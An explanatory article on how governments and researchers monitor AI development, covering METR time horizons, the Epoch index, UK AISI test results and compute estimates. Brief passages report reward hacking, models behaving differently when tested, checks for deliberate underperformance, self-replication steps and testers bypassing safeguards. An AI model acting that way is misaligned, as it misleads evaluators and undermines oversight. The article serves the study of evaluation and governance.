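# Monitoring AI Development for Safety and Governance

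## What monitoring AI development means and why it was proposed

Monitoring AI development means continuously tracking what AI systems can do, what goes into building them, where people use them, what goes wrong, and what may come next. The broad form of this work, landscape monitoring, systematically covers many developers. University groups, non-profit organisations, companies and government institutes all do some of it. A company that checks the outputs of one running model is doing something narrower, though its findings can inform landscape monitoring.

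Much of the vocabulary comes from *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), a proposal by Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic. They argued that governments should build the capacity to measure AI continually.

### Measurement, monitoring and horizon scanning

Measurement, in their definition, means gathering information that reduces expected uncertainty about something. The word "expected" is included because a test that someone had good reason to think would narrow the range of answers can instead leave everybody more confused. A measurement also doesn't have to produce a number. For example, finding out whether any hospital in a region uses AI to sort patients by urgency would count.

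Monitoring means repeating the same measurement over time to detect changes. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested commercial facial recognition systems from several companies and found that they performed unequally across genders and skin types. IBM later updated its product. A year after the project, the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant disparities between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark class both as periodic audits. A government that ran such tests continuously would be monitoring, and could track how performance changes as vendors update their systems, when an old audit result may not hold for the version now on sale. It could also compare trends across several areas of AI, which Whittlestone and Clark call meta-monitoring. For example, if AI tools for attacking computer systems were improving much faster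 than tools for defending them, a government might want to fund defence.

All of this assumes that somebody has already decided what to measure. Horizon scanning is an organised search for early signs of developments that existing measures do not yet track. The British civil service has used it for years on many subjects. The Government Analysis Function's *Horizon scanning and futures thinking* describes analysts who read research papers and media reports and interview experts, looking for "weak signals", or emerging issues that could grow in significance, rather than trying to predict the future. The official definition in the Government Office for Science's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight 2025* (2025) places the search "beyond the Parliamentary term". Looking that far ahead is difficult for AI because it changes quickly. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026),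 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete went from under ten minutes of human work to about half an hour in one year.

### Models, tests and a change of name

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, where "general-purpose" means able to do a wide variety of tasks. A model can lose this status without changing, if newer models surpass it. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its parameters, the numbers set during training, are public. This makes outside testing easier, but the developer cannot see what people do with their copies. IISD, a sustainable-development institute, notes in its summary of the safety report that misuse of these models is especially hard to prevent and trace.

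A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, usually on a fixed set of tasks. Its result depends partly on elicitation, which means testers' efforts to get the model's best performance through tools, prompts, computing power or further training. A low score can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the testers did too little elicitation.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), telling US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that the new term takes over the statutory definition of AI, roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. Existing statutes and regulations keep the old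 term. Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that outside the federal government, "superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. A federal notice about "SI", however, may concern ordinary software. Giella also found both terms on the websites of federal departments. California has ordered its own agencies to keep using "AI".

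This can mislead people who monitor by counting words. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) records that Stanford University's AI Index tracked political attention to AI by searching the websites of 25 countries' legislatures for the phrase "artificial intelligence". The same search of US agency documents would now suggest that interest had dropped when it had not.

### From signal to action

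Monitoring can change something only if a source provides information, someone assesses it, and someone with authority acts on the assessment.

Suppose the source is a series of monthly tests in which a university group gives the leading models the same 40 tasks. Each task asks the model to break into a simulated controller of the kind that runs pumps at a waterworks. For a year, no model solves more than 2 tasks. The signal is a jump in May, when a newly published open-weight model solves 11.

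An analyst at a government institute then has to work out what the jump means. She finds that the answers to 3 of the tasks had leaked onto the internet, where the new model probably picked them up in training, so she drops those tasks. She also learns that the group had given the models better tools that month. When she reruns the previous best model with the same tools, it solves 4 of the remaining 37 tasks, and the new model solves 8. The apparent jump of more than fivefold shrinks to a doubling. That is still worrying, and an engineer confirms that the simulated controllers resemble older equipment that many waterworks still use.

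The analyst cannot give orders to waterworks, so she warns the water regulator, which can. In this story, the regulator had set a capability threshold, a level of ability fixed in advance at which stated precautions become compulsory. Once any model solves 6 of the tasks, operators must take the old controllers off the internet, which takes them ten weeks. The warning reaches the regulator on 1 June, and the analyst expects usable attacks from 1 September. That gives a lead time (the time between a warning and when the precaution must be in place) of about thirteen weeks. If she had spent another month on her checks, only about nine weeks would have remained, too few for operators to finish. Withdrawing the model would not solve the problem, because thousands of people already have copies.

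In August one operator finds that an AI agent got into its network and looked for a pump controller that staff had disconnected the week before. This is a near miss, an event that caused no incident but could foreseeably have caused one. If the pumps had stopped, it would have been an incident, an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, although laws and databases draw the line between the two in different places. The regulator can't infer much from one near miss about how common such attacks are. To calculate a rate, it would also need to know the exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred, and nobody has that figure for an open-weight model.

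Monitoring can fail at any step, and Whittlestone and Clark worried most about the last one. They described a "natural failure mode" in which a government funds a measurement body that has no proper connection to decision-makers and produces the wrong kinds of information for them. They proposed starting with small pilot projects, each answering a question that a particular policy team had already asked.

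### The case for public monitoring

Whittlestone and Clark begin their argument with cases where governments were caught off guard. Companies had deployed facial recognition widely, tools for faking video had improved, and recommendation systems were steering what people watched. When officials wanted to know more about the consequences, they convened experts, a process Whittlestone and Clark judged "too ad-hoc and slow". They grant that such a meeting is sometimes the best method, particularly where very little is known. But someone first has to notice that a meeting is needed, and they think that often requires continuous monitoring.

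They also thought the surprises were avoidable. The technologies had been in research for well over a decade, and researchers routinely published their scores on standard tests. Researchers could also use scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it, to estimate roughly how well future systems would perform.

If the test results were public all along, governments lacked people to assess them more than they lacked data. This fits the proposal, which aimed in part to build up government staff who understand the technology. But it is unclear whether better-informed governments would have acted differently. In the paper's clearest example of a measurement leading to change, IBM's response to Gender Shades, a company acted rather than a government.

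Bengio and colleagues call a more recent version of the case the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Monitoring can shorten the wait, though how much evidence is enough remains a political judgement.

The 2021 paper proposed that governments track:

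- **Deployed systems:** their biases, their robustness in new environments and their potential for misuse, along with a national record of concrete cases of harm.
- **Effects on society:** for these, governments would often have to pay for new measures, because none existed.
- **Research:** which subfields attract attention and which are making progress, judged by publications and standard tests. Computer vision, for instance, accounted for 31.7% of AI preprints in 2020.
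- **Inputs:** computing power, data, talent and funding, and who controls how much of each.
- **Particular domains:** how mature the technology is in, say, medical diagnosis or software that attacks other software.
- **Adoption:** how far each sector of the economy uses AI, and for which tasks.

Whittlestone and Clark describe six uses for monitoring, and safety in the sense of preventing disasters is only part of the list. Early warning comes last. The other uses include ranking products by fairness, so that vendors compete to improve, and comparing the research strength of countries.

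They closed with three predictions of what would happen if governments did nothing. Companies would exploit the lack of monitoring to deploy AI that harmed others, and governments would have no tools to respond. Governments would fall further behind companies in their knowledge of AI, so unwelcome surprises would lead to hurried and badly informed laws. Other organisations would fill the information gap, most likely ones funded by the private sector whose measurements served narrow commercial interests.

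These predictions are hard to score because they described what would happen if governments did not act, and governments have since done some monitoring. The phrase "some version of the following" also makes them easier to count as correct. The second has early support. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training computing power, citing competition and safety. The third looks only partly right. Among the trackers that the Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed that year, venture capitalists wrote one well-known annual report, but non-profits ran the main database of AI incidents and the main dataset on the computing power behind large models.

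### What Britain could not see in 2023

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body founded by the Nuffield Foundation, applied the 2021 definitions to the UK government. It concluded that the government lacked the infrastructure and tools to track AI effectively, and that outside trackers could not make up for this. Annual reports went out of date within months. Some projects had stopped, and others depended on unpaid volunteers. The incident database relied on news stories and users' submissions, so it probably captured conspicuous failures better than small, pervasive ones. The dataset on large models covered more than 500, but only those whose developers had published information about them.

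Unlike these groups, a government can require companies to report in a standard format and can receive commercial secrets in confidence. British regulators already held some of the relevant knowledge, each in its own field; the medicines regulator, for example, had long dealt with makers of diagnostic devices. But a single general-purpose model could underlie products in dozens of fields. Each regulator would then have to examine the same model separately and send its developer overlapping demands, so the institute suggested a central body to deal with developers directly.

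Ministers had promised something similar. A March 2023 white paper included central functions for horizon scanning and for assessing risks across sectors, but the first versions were not due for more than a year. The institute wanted pilots immediately: a national repository of AI harms, regular figures on the use of computing power, and notice from companies before they trained large new models. To support the repository, it cited a survey in which 96% of 51 experts agreed that frontier developers should report safety incidents and near misses to the state. The respondents came from those developers and from academic and civil-society groups working on frontier AI, so the agreement was within a small field and included people whose employers would have to do the reporting.

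### An assumption about access that has aged

The request for notice of training runs went beyond what Whittlestone and Clark proposed. In a footnote they wrote that governments would test what was commercially available and would not seek anything "beyond the information a standard customer could expect to get". They allowed for some confidential exchange with industry on security matters. Otherwise governments could learn what they needed from products on the market, which kept the proposal cheap and easy for companies to accept.

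Testing AI models as a customer would no longer works at the frontier, because the leading developers now hold stronger models than the ones they sell. A government that tests this way learns about a stronger model only when it goes on sale, and by then most of the lead time may have gone.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that sets out how federal officials should check the most advanced AI systems for dangers to national security, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) adds that the government will ask for a month of access before a model is released, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. An access period tied to release is of little use for a model that its developer uses only internally.

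## Measuring what AI systems can do and how fast it changes

Testers need a scale for comparing a model with earlier ones. Percentage scores work poorly because a test that was hard for one generation of models is often easy for the next, and 60% on one test can't be compared directly with 60% on another. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit research group METR, proposed human working time as the scale. Its measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

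A task's length here means how long it takes a skilled person, not how long the model works on it. AI agents (models that use software tools to work through many steps) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### From a set of tasks to a time horizon

The work starts with choosing tasks. The 2025 paper used 170, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Converting data from one format to another, with the rules inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes. Seven machine learning research problems take eight hours each, and the longest tasks take about 30 hours. A program scores each result, so testers can rerun the whole set on every new model, but this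 limits the set to work that a computer can mark.

METR then hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. The first round took more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. When too few people succeed at a task, METR uses an expert's figure instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR used such figures for 29% of the 228 tasks in its enlarged set.

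How long a task takes depends heavily on who does it. METR asked outside contractors to fix problems in its own code, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours, and it might take someone who knows the project ten minutes.

Testers connect the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. They adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then run the model six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. METR says all this typically takes at least one to two weeks.

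Each run counts as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

p = σ(β × (log h − log m)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of success, m is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit finds the h and β that best match the results. When m equals h, the two logarithms cancel and σ(0) is one half. So h is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time.

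Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.86, using natural logarithms. The formula gives it an 80% chance of completing a 24-minute task and a 23% chance of completing an eight-hour task. That value of β is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the curve also held for very short tasks, the same model's 99% horizon would be about 35 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

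A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. GPT-5, for instance, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From one model to a trend

To get a trend, METR repeats the procedure for each new model and plots the horizon against the model's release date. If the horizon grows exponentially, it follows

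h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/D)

where h0 is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then, and D is the doubling time. Take a rise from 2 hours to 16 hours in 12 months. Sixteen is eight times two, and eight is 2 × 2 × 2, so the horizon has doubled three times and D is 12/3, or 4 months. If the second measurement is uncertain, so is D. Had the true figure been 8 hours, D would be 6 months, and had it been 32 hours, D would be 3.

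Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240) for models released between 2019 and early 2025. It rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which is nearly twelve doublings. Growth was faster after 2023, with a doubling time of 129 days (interval 104 to 158), according to a later METR estimate given in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

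The trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. If METR's human times were all too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the ratios between horizons would not change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a re-analysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), supports this. Allowing for errors in the human times always changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28 to 47%. The trend would also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because its times for long tasks would then be too short relative to its times for short ones. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

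Nguyen and Fithian question whether each doubling represents the same amount of progress. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 models, and it predicted results held back from the fit better than METR's method did. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in this range were hardly any more difficult for the models. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon, about 4 minutes, was near the start of the flat stretch, so some of the growth in the models that followed probably exaggerates how much they had improved. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

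### How long the horizons are now

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of four months, that interval spans more than a year of progress. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports the figure in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* but advises against taking it literally. METR had first reported about 14.5 hours, but lowered the estimate after finding a mistake in its fitting. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

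*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That pace is within the earlier interval of 104 to 158 days for the doubling time, so it is consistent with either a steady or an accelerating trend.

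| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | Cotra |
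| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | Faisal |

The rows come from different versions of the task set, so small differences between them mean little.

In its update, METR also tested models on work that a computer cannot easily mark. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a likely reason. Developers improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results and is harder to apply when nobody can quickly check them. A model's success on week-long programming tasks is therefore a poor guide to how well it would do at a week of deciding what to research.

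### One index from many tests

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the field, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses item-response theory, statistical methods that educational testers developed to compare people who took different exams. The method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. Suppose model A has taken tests 1 and 2, and model B has taken tests 2 and 3. Their scores on test 2 show which model is stronger and roughly by how much. Given that difference, A's score on test 1 and B's score on test 3 show which of those tests is harder. A harder test can then replace an old one while keeping the index comparable over time, as long as enough models have taken both.

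Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The order changes when Epoch uses only some of the tests. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics, but scored 164 on software engineering, against 167 for Fable 5.1. Someone who used the overall index to find the most capable programmer would therefore get the wrong answer. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places.

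The index has no natural unit. A horizon of four hours is twice a horizon of two, at least in human time, but a model that scores 166 on the index is not 1.2% more capable than one that scores 164 in any useful sense. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes the same objection to benchmarks in general. They can show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better, which is needed to measure the speed of progress. A small gain in score may be a large gain in ability, or the reverse.

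Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Laboratories have worked hardest on those subjects, and computers can check the answers. Epoch warns that the speed-up may not extend to other kinds of work.

Epoch also tried the leading models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for employees. To estimate the gap between index scores and real work, the commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted the scores into METR horizons at 80% reliability and compared them with data that OpenAI and Google had published on AI use in their own research. The converted horizons were 33 times as long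 as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that difference may come from the conversion, or from the fact that METR's tasks are for people with no background in a project, while a company's researchers have plenty. But even a much smaller gap would matter to a government that read the chart as a measure of how much work AI can take over.

### What Britain's testers found

The UK government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 and for two years shared its results mainly with officials and AI companies. In December 2025 it published AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 models. The tests include written questions, long tasks such as drafting laboratory instructions, and cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. Testers usually ran each task ten times per model, and the charts show the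 best result so far. AISI chose to show trends rather than rank companies, so the report is more useful for judging how fast the field is advancing than for making decisions about any one product.

In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks. Two years later the best model completed 50%, and in 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one of the tasks meant for experts with ten years' experience. The length of cyber task that models could complete half the time was doubling about every eight months, which AISI regarded as an upper bound on the doubling time. Models' success rate on software tasks that would take a person an hour rose from under 5% to over 40%.

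On AISI's open-ended biology questions, people with doctorates averaged 38% and the best models scored roughly 61%. AISI also tested some models' experimental instructions in a real laboratory and found that they worked. People without scientific training had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions for recovering a virus when they used AI rather than the internet alone. Recovering a virus takes more than written instructions, though, and models still struggled to design plasmids (rings of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish.

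AISI got round companies' safeguards on every system it tested. The time this took an expert ranged from ten minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later. Models' success rate on simplified steps towards self-replication, such as buying computing power, rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. They did worse at the later steps of copying themselves to other machines and staying there.

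Some of the cyber findings were soon out of date. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, counting from late 2024 and requiring 80% reliability. The Trends Report had found that models seldom got through even the second or third stage of one nine-stage cyber range when they tried each stage separately. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated corporate network that nobody was defending, and GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to do so, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

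AISI's ranges in general are easier targets than a well-defended company. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and that a model faces no penalty for setting off alerts. Experts build each network with a chain of vulnerabilities for the attacker to follow. Success on a range is therefore weak evidence that a model could attack a company whose security staff are watching. Failure is also hard to interpret, because a model that stalls may lack the hacking skill for one step or may be unable to sustain a long plan. The April results nonetheless prompted international warnings about the risk of cyberattacks.

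### How far behind are the open-weight models?

Open-weight models take time to catch up with closed models, whose parameters stay private. Defenders can use that time to prepare, which matters because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have copies. In mid-2026, AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

AISI measured the lag by finding the closed model that performed most like each open-weight model and counting the months between their release dates. It used 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and several cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that an expert would take roughly 20 hours to complete it. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the range, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released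 in November 2025. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the best open-weight model can handle tasks between a third and a little over half as long as those the best closed model can.

Cost also matters when assessing the risk of misuse. At developers' advertised prices, a long run on a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model.

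The real lag may be shorter or longer than AISI's figure. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so they may be somewhat stronger than they looked. But the comparison starts from the day a closed model went on sale, and developers have their strongest models for some time before that. The open-weight models had also matched only closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI says it can't predict from its result whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

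### How the measures break, and what testers do about it

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cyber test. Even a much stronger model could not score noticeably higher on these. Saturation also makes time horizons harder to estimate, because METR's curve needs both successes and failures to locate its midpoint. When a model fails at hardly anything, the midpoint lies beyond the longest tasks and has to be extrapolated. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no CoT time horizon* reports this problem in tests where the model was not allowed to write out its reasoning. The model scored 98% or more on 10 of 37 benchmarks, and the usual curve no longer fitted well.

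Harder tasks solve this problem only temporarily. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) announced an enlarged task set at the end of January, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described that set as nearly saturated. If the best model's time horizon doubles every four months, a set whose longest tasks are eight times as long as the model's current horizon will be saturated in a year.

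Long tasks are also scarce. Cotra counted 19 in METR's set that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably, so whether its horizon came out at 8 hours or 30 depended largely on a handful of tasks. Such tasks are expensive because people have to be timed doing them. METR typically wants about four attempts at each, which for a 40-hour task means 160 hours of expert work. Sixteen such tasks would take more time than all the attempts in the first round. METR therefore relies on experts' estimates for many long tasks, which saves money but adds error, and it publishes wide intervals and a warning. AISI's ranges offer an alternative. Testers count how many of the 32 steps a model completes, so even a single failed run shows how far the model got.

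Better elicitation can noticeably raise a model's score. AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave one model for cyber tasks, and the model's success rate on practice tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the best set of tools and instructions, the model also needed only about 13% as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) to reach 25% success. A tester with a small budget could easily have missed an ability that a more patient attacker would find.

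Testers tune their tools on practice tasks, so that tuning doesn't inflate the final score, and they state how many tokens they allowed. When they change their tools, they also need to rerun older models, as the analyst in the waterworks example did. METR did this for 14 of its 33 models in January, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier intervals. It could not rerun some of the others because their developers had withdrawn them.

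A test can also overstate a model's abilities. Agents sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Metavert records that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Automatic searches can flag suspicious runs, but people still have to read them, which takes more time for longer runs.

Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so testers try to make tests resemble real use. They also check a model's answers and internal activity for signs of deliberate underperformance.

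Averages can hide unreliable performance. GPT-5's 50% horizon, for instance, averaged over tasks that it always solved and tasks that it always failed. Evaluators can address this by running each task several times and counting it as solved only if the model succeeds every time. Under a similar rule, the number of METR tasks longer than eight hours that Claude Opus 4.6 is counted as solving falls from 14 to four.

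Occasional failures matter most for agents, which have to get many steps right in a row. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, independently of the others, an agent completes a job of twenty steps only 54% of the time. Testers can make such weaknesses easier to see by publishing an 80% horizon beside the 50% one, as METR does. They can also break an average down by subject, as Epoch does with separate scores for mathematics and software engineering.

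## Watching computing power and research inside the laboratories

Computing power is visible before there is a model whose capabilities can be tested, because a developer planning a large training run must first find a site, a power supply and tens of thousands of specialised chips. Looking this early also matters if governments are to keep the option of prohibiting very large training runs, as Barnett (2026) wants. He argues in *The Closing Window* that restraint becomes much harder once a dangerous model exists. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a few are enough to run it. The parameters of the leading open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer that deleted every copy of a model of that size might have no way of proving it to a rival government.

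Advanced chips are also fairly easy to track for now. A few factories make virtually all of them, and Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

### Estimating the computing power behind a model

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A simple estimate multiplies four quantities:

C = N × R × U × T

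N is the number of chips, R is the number of operations each chip can perform per second at full speed, and T is the length of the run in seconds. U is utilisation, the share of full speed that the chips reach. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, the run takes 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6, or about 3 × 10^26 operations.

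The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10^26. The training run in the example would pass the European threshold on its third day and the Californian one on its 29th. By the end, it would have used about 30 times the European threshold and three times the Californian one.

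Outsiders rarely know all four quantities. Utilisation of 30% instead of 40% would lower the total to 2.3 × 10^26, and 50% would raise it to 3.9 × 10^26. If the number of chips might also be half or double the estimate, the range widens to between 1.2 and 7.8 × 10^26. Even the bottom of this nearly sevenfold range is above both thresholds. A crude estimate is therefore often good enough to tell whether a law applies, unless the run is close to a threshold.

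A second method estimates computing power from the size of the model and its training data, without information about the chips. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so the total is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same as Meta's own figure. This method works only when a developer publishes both numbers, and OpenAI stopped doing so with GPT-4.

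### Reading a data centre from outside

To find N, outsiders first estimate how much electricity the site can use. Satellite images taken months apart show how far construction has got and how much cooling equipment is on or beside the buildings. Nearly all the power that chips draw turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives a rough idea of the site's power capacity. Permits for backup generators and filings by the local power company provide separate figures for comparison. Epoch AI maintains a public database of large AI data centres using such evidence.

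If a site's capacity is estimated at 120 to 180 megawatts, and each chip draws 1.2 to 1.6 kilowatts including its share of cooling and networking, the site could hold between 75,000 and 150,000 chips. Chip sales provide a check on these estimates. Dividing a manufacturer's chip revenue by the average price gives a rough count of the chips it has sold, and the estimates for all sites should not add up to more than that.

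Capacity is only an upper limit, since a finished hall may still be half empty. Satellite images also can't show who is renting the chips, or whether the renters are training a new model or serving customers with an old one. Barnett adds that smuggled chips may leave no trace in financial or supply-chain records, and that governments may refuse to let anyone count the chips in military data centres. He worries more about the number of untracked chips than about their share, because even if 95% of the world's chips were in known buildings, the rest might be enough for a large secret training run.

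Governments could learn more than outsiders by asking data-centre operators directly. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, reports that the research organisation RAND advised the United States to develop tools for understanding frontier AI at home and abroad, including the computing power it relies on.

### What a count of operations misses

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. According to estimates Barnett collected, the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, an ability that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 in a year and drop below the European threshold in the fourth year. At the high end, it would be below both thresholds within a year. Legislators who want a threshold to keep covering the same abilities would have to keep lowering it, and it would then apply to more and more developers.

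Some of this progress comes from data, which satellites can't detect. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model design and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data had reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is below the low end of Barnett's range. But their largest runs used 10^19 operations, about a thirty-millionth of the run in the example, and some improvements may help only at larger scales. They also had to leave out whatever the leading companies keep secret.

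Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger, stronger one, can pass on some of the larger model's ability. A count of the operations used to train the smaller model leaves out those used to train the larger one. A model well below a compute threshold may therefore have gained much of its ability from one far above it.

Developers can also spend computing power after training, by letting a model reason for longer before it answers, and the training total doesn't include this. Barnett argues that this is less of a problem if a model becomes dangerous only with an enormous amount of reasoning, because only the owners of large clusters could run it that way, and large clusters are the easiest to monitor. Training spread over many small sites would be harder to catch, because each site might be below the size that a government tracks.

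### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is a more direct measure of what a developer has achieved with its chips and data. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Afterwards, testers give it text that was not in the training data and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

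L = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pn) / n

If a model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, its loss on them would be (0.69 + 1.39) / 2, or 1.04. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.8, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. The loss is therefore also called "log-perplexity", and lower values of both are better.

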